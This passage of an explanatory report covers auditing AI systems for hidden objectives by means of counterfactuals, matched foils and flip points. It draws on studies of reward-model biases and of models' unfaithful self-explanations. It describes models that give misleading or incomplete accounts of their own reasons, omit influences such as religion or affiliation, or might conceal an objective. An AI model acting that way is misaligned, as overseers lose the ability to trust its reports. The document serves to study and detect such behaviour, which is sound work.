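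Even the company that supplies the counterfactuals can find them difficult to compute. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects the known results. For simple linear models and single decision trees, an algorithm can find the nearest counterfactual in *polynomial time*, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For ReLU networks (a common type of neural network) and *ensembles* (which combine many models), the problem is NP-hard. Computer scientists generally believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for such problems (the P ≠ NP assumption).

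Even approximately optimal counterfactuals can be hard to find. Artelt and colleagues scored each counterfactual by adding the size of its change to its error in reaching the desired output. Assuming P ≠ NP, they proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a score within even an exponentially large factor of the best one. This holds for neural networks with a single hidden layer and for sums of decision trees. The proofs concern yes-or-no features and worst cases, and the researchers note that quick methods without guarantees often give useful explanations.

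An auditor who gets only labels can search for the counterfactual herself by changing one feature at a time, then two, and so on. With 1,000 features, finding a counterfactual that requires three changes this way could take about 167 million queries. *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives a method that needs far fewer queries for *monotone* models, in which raising a feature can never turn a yes into a no. A model that always prefers cheaper and better offers, with a bonus for affiliation, is monotone.

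If d is the number of features and k is the number that have to change, brute force needs up to about d^k queries. The new method replaces d with S, but multiplies the exponent by a constant and the total by log d. S is the largest number of features that could each change the label on their own, starting from any one input, and it is often far smaller than d. Blanc and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do substantially better in general.

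There is often more than one nearest counterfactual, so a company that has to report one can usually choose which. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, tried to list all the nearest counterfactuals for 3,755 predictions by tree ensembles, defining the nearest as those that change the fewest features. In 428 cases the search did not finish within its five-minute limit. In the others, the number of equally near counterfactuals ranged from 1 to 17,697, with a median of 19.

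Another proposed kind of answer gives a set of changes with no unnecessary member and a list of features to hold fixed. If the changes are made and the listed features stay fixed, the new label is certain whatever happens to the remaining features. For example, if supplier A loses an order, the answer might be that A would have won with a price 5% lower, provided that it remained affiliated. If the list is also minimal, every feature on it affects the label for some input, so this answer would expose the favouritism even though it doesn't propose changing A's affiliation.

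Computing such an answer typically took half a second for the tree ensembles and less than a tenth of a second for neural networks, though the largest of these networks had only 1,121 parameters. The answer usually changed a single feature. An older, widely used method that searches for a nearby input by numerical optimisation changed a median of 16 features in the same tree ensembles. If affiliation were one of 16 changed features, the auditor would have little reason to suspect it until she had restored its original value and asked again.

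Explaining many decisions at once can be computationally easier than explaining one. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) looked for small sets of features that, when varied, change the label with at least a chosen probability. They call these "contrastive reasons", although they involve no specific foil. When the probability is averaged over a fixed dataset, an algorithm can find a set with no unnecessary features in polynomial time for any model that is quick to run. For a single decision by a neural network or a tree ensemble, the same task is NP-hard.

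This suits an auditor, who usually cares more about a pattern than about one order. But the set may leave out affiliation if price and quality are enough to reach the chosen probability, so she would have to ask about it separately.

### When the company may not be truthful

Suppose the company gives correct labels but may lie in its explanations. When it offers x′ as a counterfactual for x, it claims that x′ has a different label from x and that every input closer to x has the same label as x. The auditor can check the first claim by sending x′ as a query. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) proves that checking the second is co-NP-complete, even for someone who knows the model's exact formula. One closer counterfactual is enough to refute the second claim, but all known general methods of confirming it can require an impossibly long search.

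Yadav and colleagues suggest looking for a refutation by sampling. The auditor draws random inputs closer to x than x′ is. If one of them has a different label from x, it replaces x′ and she repeats the search within the smaller distance. They acknowledge that this may not always work well, and the number of features is one reason. If the boundary is straight and x′ is 25% farther away than the true nearest counterfactual, about one random input in 19 exposes the lie when there are two features, but only about one in 430,000 does when there are 20.

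Anchors also take many samples to check. Standard bounds require about 18,400 samples to estimate what share of an anchor's inputs have the stated label, to within one percentage point and with 95% confidence. Testing 299 random pairs could detect, with the same confidence, a feature that matters in 1% of pairs. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend ignoring anchors and testing pairs directly if the company is likely to lie.

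A company can also mislead the auditor with explanations that are individually true. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes a provider, Bob, who claims to choose counterfactuals only by how close they are. In fact he also avoids any that mention sex, relationship or marital status. Even with all the code that Bob discloses, the auditor can only check that his answers fit the procedure he described, and cannot establish that he described all of it. His selected answers are on average farther away than they should be, which may give him away. But whenever several counterfactuals are equally close, he can leave out the revealing ones at no cost. (Companies can manipulate explanation methods in other ways too.)

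False labels are a more serious problem, because the auditor uses labels to check everything else. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, studied an owner who watches the auditor's running estimate of unfairness and falsifies answers to hide the unfairness. Their auditor compares members of different groups (for the purchasing assistant, these could be affiliated and unaffiliated suppliers) to estimate the largest gap between any two groups' average outcomes, without reconstructing the model.

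The method still works if each part of an answer is false with probability below one half, though it may need more queries. An owner who falsified every comparison involving an affiliated supplier would exceed that limit. As in the university admissions example, a gap between groups doesn't prove that group membership caused it.

If the company takes all its labels and explanations from a model other than the one in use, the auditor cannot detect this by querying, because the answers are consistent with one another and accurately describe that other model. Yadav and colleagues suggest having the company give its model to a trusted third party, who would answer the queries. The auditor would still need some assurance that the company had handed over the right model.

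They also note that an auditor who already has some genuine labels can catch a company that lies about them. The purchasing company has such labels in its record of past recommendations, so its auditor could resubmit old orders and check whether the same suppliers win. If the assistant always gives the same answer to the same offers and nobody has updated it since, a different winner would show that the company had substituted another system. Matching winners would be weaker evidence that the assistant is the real one, because a substitute could match it on every recorded order and still differ on the pairs the auditor invents to test for affiliation.

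## Choosing foils to test for a hidden objective

An auditor who writes her own offers can put any foil she likes in front of the purchasing assistant. She can then learn from what it chooses, even if she distrusts everything it writes about its reasons. Suppose she knows that it scores offers by a weighted sum but doesn't know the weights. If it recommends A when B was also available, then

w·(f(A) − f(B)) > 0

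where w is the list of weights, and f(A) and f(B) are the two offers' values on each feature.

Every possible list of weights is a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The condition cuts this space in half along a flat surface through the origin, and the true weights must lie on one side. Each further foil adds another such condition, and the auditor keeps only the weights that satisfy all of them.

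How much she learns from a comparison depends on the foil. In the earlier example, B was unaffiliated, equal to A on quality, and ahead by 0.2 on the price score. If the assistant picks A over B, she learns that affiliation has more than 0.2 times the weight of price. C is affiliated, as A is, so she learns nothing about the weight of affiliation when A beats C. D was unaffiliated and worse than A on both price and quality, so A's win over D rules out only an assistant with a strong bias against affiliated suppliers.

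### Matching, and breaking correlations

The most direct test is to choose a fact and foil that match on the declared criteria and differ only in the suspected factor. The auditor should repeat each question with the affiliation moved to the other supplier and with the offers in the opposite order, in case the assistant favors a particular name or position.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) used matching to interpret a preference for cheap products. Its experiments covered 17 language models and more than 80,000 trials. One model, Llama 4 Maverick, favoured the cheaper option by 93 percentage points, compared with about 9 points for human participants. The models' preference largely disappeared when the researchers made prices and ratings equal, which is evidence against the models liking some other feature that cheap products tend to share. Conversely, if a preference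 remains after an auditor has matched price and quality, it must come from something else.

Matching one feature at a time doesn't help if two features always occur together, like affiliation and the shared warehouse in the earlier example. The auditor can then constrain only the sum of their weights, so she needs offers that have one feature without the other.

Randomisation does this for many features at once. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) generated 500 versions of a mock shopping page for each product category. Each version shuffled the positions of eight products, assigned tags such as "Sponsored" at random, and randomly altered prices, ratings and review counts. Since chance alone decided which product got which tag, if a tag changed how often agents chose a product, the tag itself must have been the cause. An auditor who assigns affiliation at random likewise breaks its correlation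 with every other feature on average, including features she hasn't thought of.

Marketing researchers run similar experiments on people. According to *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026), conjoint analysis, which measures how consumers trade one product attribute against another, has been a core method since the 1970s. Its adaptive version adjusts later questions to earlier answers. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) gives a rule for choosing the next question. For each candidate pair, one calculates how much of the remaining space of weights each of the two possible answers would remove. The best pair is the one whose less informative answer removes the most, so that the question is useful whichever answer is given.

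### The flip point

A matched pair can show that affiliation matters, but not how much. To measure that, the auditor gives the unaffiliated foil a growing advantage on a declared criterion until the recommendation switches to it.

The assistant's weights were 0.5 for price, 0.4 for quality and 0.3 for affiliation. If quality is equal, an affiliated supplier wins until the foil's lead on the price score reaches 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. If price scores run from 0 to 1, the auditor has to start with an expensive affiliated offer to leave room for a lead that large. For example, an affiliated supplier with a price score of 0.2 and an unaffiliated one with 0.8 tie at 0.68 when both have a quality score of 0.7.

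The auditor doesn't know the weights, but she can find the flip by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. The table assumes she starts out knowing only that the flip lies between 0 and 1.

| Foil's lead on price score | Recommended supplier | Flip point lies between |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Affiliated | 0.5 and 1 |
| 0.75 | Foil | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 0.625 | Foil | 0.5 and 0.625 |
| 0.5625 | Affiliated | 0.5625 and 0.625 |

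Ten questions would locate it to within about 0.001. The result measures how much the system values affiliation, in units the company understands. If 0.1 on the price score corresponds to €1,000, the assistant will let the company pay up to €6,000 more for an affiliated supplier of the same quality.

She should repeat the measurement at other levels of quality. If affiliation adds a fixed bonus, the flip point stays at 0.6. If affiliation instead doubled the weight on quality, the flip point would be 0.56 when both offers had a quality of 0.7, and 0.24 when both had 0.3. A flip point that changes with quality shows that the favouritism interacts with a declared criterion. Varying the size of the order would also show whether the assistant favours affiliates only on large orders.

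Economists call such a measure *willingness to pay*, and researchers have begun to estimate it for language models. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had models choose between hotel rooms in 240 randomly generated pairs. The rooms differed in view, floor, cancellation terms, price and a few other features. The researchers fitted a statistical model of choice to all the answers and used the coefficients to derive the price of each feature, instead of searching for each flip. *PriceBench* (2026) does something similar for booking agents and expresses the value of one extra review point in dollars for a $250 room.

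An auditor who only wants to know whether the assistant is acceptable can stop much earlier. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) proposes a "driver's test", a short list of questions that any system with acceptable values will answer correctly and other systems won't. For affiliation, two questions could be enough, each comparing an affiliated and an unaffiliated supplier of equal quality. The unaffiliated supplier leads by 0.05 on the price score in one question, and the affiliated supplier leads by the same amount in the other. If the assistant picks the cheaper supplier both times, affiliation counts for less than 0.05 on the price score, whether it helps or hurts a supplier.

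Brown and colleagues built such tests for simulated robots. In a small world of coloured squares, two questions were enough to verify a robot. The first checked that it preferred going to its goal over wandering, and the second that it preferred crossing more land over entering the water. For a driving simulator, they started from 100 answered questions, and one test with six of them, using preferences from a simulated person, still classified every case correctly. In a pilot with real human preferences, accuracy was 72%.

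These tests assume that the robot acts rationally on a weighted sum of features that the tester knows. In the purchasing case, an auditor who leaves affiliation off the list of features could build a test that the biased assistant passes.

### Noisy answers and missing flip points

A language model may recommend different suppliers when asked the same question twice, which is a problem for an auditor who treats each answer as a definite cut in the range of possible values. If the assistant happens to choose the foil at a lead of 0.5, she discards every value above 0.5, including the true value of 0.6, and no later question can restore it. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) finds that earlier methods based on such cuts are highly vulnerable to false preference data.

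The obvious remedy is to ask each question many times, since the frequency of each answer contains extra information. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that perfectly consistent comparisons reveal only the order of the options. Inconsistent ones can also reveal how far apart the options are, if the inconsistency follows Boltzmann noise. Under this noise, the logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B is proportional to S(A) − S(B), so close decisions vary more often than clear ones.

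For example, suppose an affiliated supplier wins 95% of the time against an identical unaffiliated one. Between two unaffiliated suppliers of equal quality, the one with a lead of 0.1 on the price score wins 62% of the time. The log-odds are about 2.94 and 0.49, so affiliation has about six times the effect of that lead, equivalent to a lead of 0.6. This gives the auditor the flip point without observing a flip. But Skalse and colleagues stress that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, so she should check the result by searching for the flip directly.

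The auditor could also track how probable each set of weights is. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) describes a method that raises or lowers these probabilities with each answer and never discards a set outright. If many different sets remain probable at the end, she can see that the objective is still ambiguous.

Some systems have no flip point. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson and Shiller (2025) gave eight language models choices involving things like shutdown, deletion and capability restrictions, and varied the stakes. Of the 48 combinations of model and type of choice, 15 had a switching point within the range tested, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. For the purchasing assistant, a missing flip could mean that no discount outweighs affiliation, or that the assistant ignores price. The auditor can tell which by offering it two unaffiliated suppliers that differ only in price.

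A flip point may also apply only to the prompt that produced it. In the hotel study, the models' willingness to pay rose when the prompt described a business traveller or listed expensive past choices, and fell when it described a student or listed cheap ones. The auditor should therefore test the assistant with the instructions and purchase history it has in normal use. Several smaller models gave no usable values because they tended to pick whichever room came first or apparently preferred to pay more.

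The other offers on the list can matter too. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) studied investment choices and found that adding an option plainly worse than another one routinely changed the odds between the original two. A weighted sum with Boltzmann noise can't produce that effect. If the assistant normally sees eight offers, a flip point measured with only two may be wrong, so the auditor should measure it again with all eight.

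### Factors that nobody suspects

In all these designs, someone has to decide which factor to vary. An auditor who suspects that the assistant favours large suppliers can match offers on price and quality, vary the supplier's size, find no effect, and never test affiliation.

Settling on one kind of foil may make this worse. Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2020), in *The surprising consequences of engaging in contrastive explanation*, use the example of Alex, who ate the cake. If we ask why Alex rather than somebody else ate it, we look for differences between people, not between foods. In their experiment, 340 adults looked for patterns that predicted an outcome. The patterns were noisy and lay along several dimensions, so the most accurate predictions required finding more than one. Participants who committed to a particular contrast were worse at discovering the other patterns.

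The participants weren't auditors, and an auditor can try another contrast. But the result fits the logic of foils, since a well-matched foil directs attention to one difference by holding other factors fixed. The result suggests that an auditor should alternate between kinds of foil: another supplier for the same order, the same supplier at another time, and the same offer under another supplier's name. She could also begin with broad, randomised comparisons and move to matched pairs once something looks odd.

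### Objectives that choices cannot separate

Even an unlimited number of observed choices may fit more than one objective. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Ng and Russell, identified this as the key difficulty of inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers goals from behaviour. For any observed behaviour, a large set of reward functions would make it optimal. One of them gives every outcome the same reward, which makes any behaviour optimal.

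*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of unidentifiability. *Representational* unidentifiability is mostly a matter of units. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so it makes no difference which set the agent has. The paper also puts the indifferent agent in this class. *Experimental* unidentifiability arises when two objectives would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in any that has been tried.

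The second kind shrinks as the experimenter tries new environments. Amin and Singh proved that someone who can create any environment on a fixed set of states can remove this kind completely, with a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. Their proof supports letting an auditor invent offers instead of studying past orders. Real auditors can't create every environment, but Amin and Singh also show that when the environments come from a fixed list, repeatedly picking the most informative one is close to optimal.

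Skalse and colleagues work out exactly which rewards are consistent with each kind of data, and compare this ambiguity with what the user needs to know. The ambiguity is harmless if all of those rewards would lead to the same decisions. But they also prove that the same ambiguity can be serious in another environment.

Suppose the assistant assigns a value of 9 to ordering from A, which delivers on time 90% of the time. It might value an on-time delivery at 10 and a late one at 0, or it might value any order from A at 9, on time or not. Both give A the same average value, so they lead to the same choices. If A's on-time rate falls to 50%, the value of ordering from A drops to 5 in the first case but stays at 9 in the second. An auditor who tested only under the old delivery rate could not have predicted which would happen. She should therefore vary the delivery record in her tests. Cao, Cohen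 and Szpruch show that sufficiently different environments can reveal which values an agent has if its choices have a particular kind of randomness.

An assistant that doesn't value affiliation may still recommend affiliated suppliers because it wrongly expects them to be more reliable. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the analysis to such cases, in which the observer is uncertain about the agent's beliefs as well as its rewards. To test for a mistaken belief, the auditor can add reliable figures on delivery to every offer. If the favouritism disappears, a belief about delivery probably caused it.

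Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) raise a deeper objection in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent as a reward R together with a *planner* p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the agent's skills, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R). For any reward, some planner produces exactly this behaviour, because a planner could ignore the reward and always output π. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward, and unlike experimental unidentifiability, this problem needn't go away as the agent is observed in more environments.

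One might hope to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and they argue that the simplest pairs include absurd ones. One such pair has a reward of zero and a planner that always outputs π. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the agent in fact does, with a planner that seeks immediate reward. For any sensible pair there is also a reversed one of about the same complexity, in which the agent has the opposite goal and pursues it in exactly the wrong way. (The argument is partly informal, because program length depends on the programming language.)

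An assistant with a flip point of 0.6 might thus be a competent buyer that values affiliation. It might value only price and quality but misread affiliated suppliers' offers. Or it might be trying to get the company the worst possible deal and failing. To choose among these explanations, the auditor needs an assumption about how well the assistant pursues its goals. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) notes that most algorithms make this assumption using one of three simple models, all of which amount to treating the agent as optimal apart from some noise.

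The objection is less damaging to an audit than it sounds. On all three accounts, affiliation changes the recommendation and costs the company up to €6,000 an order, and the auditor has shown this without assuming anything about goals. She needs an assumption about goals only to call the cause an objective rather than a mistake. She can test for some mistakes. For example, if the assistant misreads a file format that only affiliated suppliers use, the favouritism will stop when she puts every offer into the same format.

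### Experiments on reward models

The closest experiments so far are on reward models, which score a language model's possible responses during training. Reward models suit foil design well because each comparison already has a fact (the higher-scoring response) and a foil (the lower-scoring one), and a researcher can edit either response and rescore it. They also matter because a language model trained on those scores may learn to pursue whatever the reward model scores highly.

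In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) used 15 preset attributes, including helpfulness, harmlessness, assertiveness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o rewrote the preferred response to be worse in that respect, or the rejected one to be better. If the reward model then changed its preference, they counted the attribute as strongly relevant to the original choice. In one example, the user wanted advice about a school exam. Making the preferred answer vague lowered its score, but the reward model still preferred it to the other response. The preference changed when the answer was rewritten to encourage cheating.

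Counting how often each attribute causes a flip across many comparisons gives a rough profile of the reward model. The researchers could partly check these profiles because they knew how the three models they compared had been trained. Only one, v2, had been trained on data about harmlessness. On comparisons involving harmful requests, v2's profile differed clearly from the other two, and harmlessness was among the attributes it was most sensitive to.

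Two models can also make the same choice for different reasons. Both v2 and an otherwise similar model, v1, preferred a response that protected the privacy of a phone number's owner when the prompt asked who the owner was. Of the attributes that lowered v2's score the most, only sensitivity and informativeness flipped its preference. Those two also flipped v1's preference, as did appropriateness, relevance and assertiveness. Jiang and colleagues conclude that v1 did not recognise the privacy problem and that v2's preference had a more trustworthy basis. That seems too strong for one example, especially as changing sensitivity flipped v1's preference too. But the changed responses did reveal a difference between the models that their choice between the original responses had not.

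The method also found a preference nobody would have requested. When a user asked about betting on dog fights, v2 correctly preferred the response that avoided the question, but scored it even higher after GPT-4o made it disrespectful to the user. Two larger reward models had similar weaknesses.

A list of 15 attributes can't reveal a preference that isn't on it. *RewardExplainer* has its language model write its own reasons instead of using a preset list. A second model then tests each reason by adding the feature it describes to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. Reasons that pass both checks become examples of good explanations for further training. The table shows the share of reasons that passed both checks on 300 new pairs of responses.

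| Reward model | Preset attributes | GPT-4o's own reasons | RewardExplainer, best version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FsfairX | 21% | 36% | 48% |
| Skywork | 23% | 35% | 41% |
| RM-Mistral | 19% | 38% | 45% |

The comparison somewhat favours RewardExplainer, because its training rewarded exactly what the test measures. The preset attributes were also at a disadvantage, because GPT-4o picked three of them for each pair, whereas Jiang and colleagues try all 15. Even so, more than half of the best system's reasons failed at least one check, so an overseer should test such a reason before accepting it.

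Passing is also a weaker result than a flip, because the score only has to move in the right direction. In one example, the question was why cattle can fly, and the proposed reason was that the better response answered directly. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the worse response raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0, and removing the direct answer from the better one lowered its score from 7.1 to 5.8. Both checks passed, but the better response still scored higher each time, so answering directly explained only part of the gap.

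To look for biases, the researchers took 50 pairs of responses and kept only the reasons from pairs where the reward model had disagreed with human judges. This is the same principle as choosing a foil that should have won on the declared criteria. They also required each reason to pass both checks, and then had another language model group and filter the results. For RM-Mistral this left six likely biases. They illustrate each with a change to the answer "You can expect around 70% accuracy", none of which makes it more useful:

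| Bias | Change to the answer |
| --- | --- |
| Padding | Repeats the same point in a second sentence |
| Prestige style | Uses more formal words, such as "anticipate" |
| Mirroring | Restates details from the user's question |
| Broadening | Mentions related measures that nobody asked about |
| Assertiveness | Replaces "can expect" with "should expect" |
| Quantified uncertainty | Adds a confidence level of 80–90% |

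The last two would be easy to miss with a preset attribute such as "confidence", since one makes the answer sound more certain and the other adds a precise-looking qualification. But the explainer can only propose differences that are visible in the two responses, and someone still has to decide which of its reasons are unrelated to quality.

To try to remove the biases, the researchers then inserted the biased features into worse responses and trained the reward models to keep preferring the better ones. On a test of resistance to such tricks, RM-Mistral's score rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. An equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the improvement did not depend on knowing the biases. For Skywork, the targeted data beat ordinary data by only 0.4 percentage points.

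## Whether language models can answer contrastive questions about themselves

The tests with invented offers don't use anything the purchasing assistant writes about its own reasons. Asking it "why A rather than B?" would take far less work, and if the auditor could trust the reply, she would hardly need the tests.

An assistant that leaves affiliation out of its answer may be unable to report the influence, because the process that generates its explanations has no access to what drove its choice. It may also be able to report the influence but fail to do so, perhaps because it is concealing its objective or because its training never taught it to disclose such influences. Most experiments provide evidence about only one of these possibilities.

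Researchers have mostly studied the counterfactual version of the question. It is easy to check, since anyone can give the model the changed input it described and see what it does.

### Models' accounts of their own boundaries

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, on three prediction tasks with few enough possible inputs to test them all. In the income task, a model reads a person's age and level of education and predicts whether the person earns more than $50,000. There are 80 ages and 24 levels of education, so the researchers could collect the model's prediction for all 1,920 combinations. The other two tasks are to predict whether a house costs more than $1.5 million and to predict heart disease.

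The researchers asked the model to revise each input so that the model would have made the opposite prediction. They then submitted the revised input in a new conversation. The revision is *valid* if the prediction flips. *Excess distance* measures how far a valid revision overshoots. It is the distance from the original input to the revised one, minus the distance from the original to the nearest input that would have flipped the prediction. The distance between two inputs is the average change per feature, as a share of that feature's range. In the house task, which has four features, one extra bedroom on a scale from one to five counts as 0.0625.

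| | Asked for any change | Asked for the smallest change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid answers, income task, average of all models | 97.1% | 36.3% |
| Answers that were exactly minimal, all models and tasks | 2.9% | 14.9% |
| o3's excess distance, income | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| o3's excess distance, house prices | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| o3's excess distance, heart disease | 0.50 | 0.02 |

When free to make any change, the models nearly always flipped their predictions, but often by making extreme changes. To get its predicted house price above $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest possible area and the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors in 46% of cases. When asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little to flip the prediction. The low excess distances in the right-hand column cover only the valid answers, many of which probably succeeded because the original input was already close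 to the boundary. No model found the exact minimum more than 32% of the time on any task.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether the models failed because the boundary moves each time someone asks, or because they couldn't calculate the distances. When the income task was reworded 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its invalid answers stayed invalid under every wording, so a moving boundary probably doesn't explain most of them. Some models were poor at calculating distances, but o3 picked the nearest of four inputs correctly in all 1,000 trials and still failed at the main task.

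The remaining possible explanation is that models fail to predict their own behaviour. In 30 samples of written reasoning, one DeepSeek model never tried to predict its own behaviour, and it often wrote about the boundary as if it belonged to some other model. Telling it to predict its own response to each candidate raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%. The researchers suggest that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

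These results suggest that the models couldn't answer correctly, since they had no apparent reason to mislead anyone about house prices. But their answers could still mislead an auditor. Suppose the assistant would pay €6,000 extra for an affiliated supplier, and she asks how much cheaper B would have had to be. If it makes the typical mistake and replies "€500", the choice will look close and the favouritism trivial. If it replies that B would have won at half the price and with better quality, that may be true, but she learns almost nothing from it. She can catch the €500 error by resubmitting the order with B's price lowered by that amount.

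Someone who asks a model how an input would have to change to get a different answer should test the revised input in a new conversation. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) asked seven open models to revise inputs from six datasets so that each would produce a specified output. One problem described a box of sweets that starts at two pounds, is tripled, gains two pounds and is then doubled. A Llama model correctly answered 16. Asked to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, the model changed the starting weight to three pounds, which gives 22. When it then solved its own revised problem, it answered 26.

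On mathematical problems like this one, validity was below 10% for six of the seven models. Leaving the earlier exchange in view changed the results sharply, raising one Mistral model's validity from 0% to 86%, apparently because it could see the answer it was supposed to reach. On hypothetical decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, the same change lowered validity for most models. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) adds that the test is sound only if a model always gives the same output for the same input. If an assistant's output varies, an auditor should therefore resubmit each revised order several times.

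Both experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on film reviews and pairs of sentences, also with older models. Each doubling of model size was associated with a 12-percentage-point rise in the share of revisions that flipped the model's prediction. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear relationship with general ability, though their smallest open model had 27 billion parameters, compared with one billion in the newer study.

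Kalyvas and colleagues also had models first identify the parts of the text they gave as reasons, then edit only those parts. The edits became smaller and more often changed words that human annotators had marked as important. But they flipped the prediction less often, so the explanations looked better while describing the models' behaviour less accurately. A model's description of how it produced an explanation can also be unreliable. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026), ChatGPT-5 attributed its explanations to formal methods, although none of the three models in the study had run any.

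Somewhat newer models have the same trouble near the boundary between refusing and complying, which matters more to their developers. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) had models including GPT-5.2 predict whether they would refuse a request. Their ability to tell requests they would refuse from those they would comply with fell by 40–75% near the boundary. They mostly erred by predicting a refusal and then complying. The study attributes the drop to the models behaving inconsistently from one attempt to the next, which was not the main problem in the income task.

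### When the rules are in plain view

A model might also fail because it reasons badly about alternatives in general. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives some evidence on this, because it had 20 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, explain decisions made by a separate set of rules that the models could read.

In one case, American rules bar a family from public housing for two independent reasons: it has more than $100,000 in assets, and it owns a suitable home. Gemma 4 12B explained the refusal by citing the assets. This is true, but if the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would still be refused because it owns the home. Arunkumar V calls an explanation *recourse-valid* if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision while the person's request stays the same.

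When a refusal had several reasons, the five leading commercial models gave recourse-valid explanations 92–99% of the time. Letting four open models reason before answering raised their rates from 40–77% to 89–99%. But most of the reasoning models fell below 80% when there were four or more independent reasons. So recent models can usually work out what would change a decision if they have the rules. This makes the failures on house prices look more like a lack of self-knowledge than a weakness in counterfactual reasoning, although the comparison is rough because the models differ in age.

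The study also suggests a way to handle Lipton's unsolved case of several differences, such as when A is both cheaper and affiliated and the assistant cites only the price. The auditor can remove the price difference and ask again. If the assistant still picks A, its answer was incomplete. Checking only whether the cited reason is true won't reveal the omission. In the study, language model judges approved nearly every explanation when asked whether its reasons were correct, but a strong judge detected the failures when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. Asking for every applicable rule, not just an explanation, helped all the open models that had room to improve.

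### What explanations do predict

An explanation could miss the exact boundary and still describe roughly how a model decides. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A second model received a case, such as a patient's details, and the first model's decision. It then predicted the first model's decision on a real case that differed in at most two features, once without the first model's explanation and once with it.

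The researchers measure the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 30%, because errors fall from 20% to 14%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to about 37%. It was lowest on moral dilemmas, at 6% on average, and highest on diagnosing diabetes, at 43%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations help human readers too, though how much depends on how researchers construct the related cases.

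Some of this help could come from any sensible explanation. To find out how much, Mayne, Kang and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had made the same decision. The models' own explanations helped more in all five model families, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points, which is good evidence that they contain some self-knowledge. But the substitutes provided about nine-tenths of the gain. The remaining tenth matters most to an auditor, because an outsider guessing at the purchasing assistant's reasons would mention price and quality rather than a hidden objective.

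Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the related case wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that when the numbers are equal, it follows the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Its stated principle favors continuing in both cases, so something else must have affected at least one choice. The only difference between the cases was the sex of the victims. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

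An auditor would want this kind of matched comparison, but a single case doesn't show that the models were hiding a preference. In the income data, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race or sex did. The researchers conclude that the models mostly had difficulty describing how they used relevant facts. They leave open whether explanations would be as informative if a model had a reason to mislead.

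### Factors that models act on but do not mention

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for influences that models leave out of their written reasoning. They call such an influence an *unverbalized bias*, using "bias" for any systematic effect, fair or not. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 considered two loan applications identical except for a sentence about religion. It rejected one, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither response gave religion as a reason. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often.

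The search is automatic and needs only black-box access:

1. A language model reads 30 sample inputs and proposes factors that might affect decisions.
2. For each factor, it writes two versions of many inputs, one that emphasises the factor and one that plays it down or removes it.
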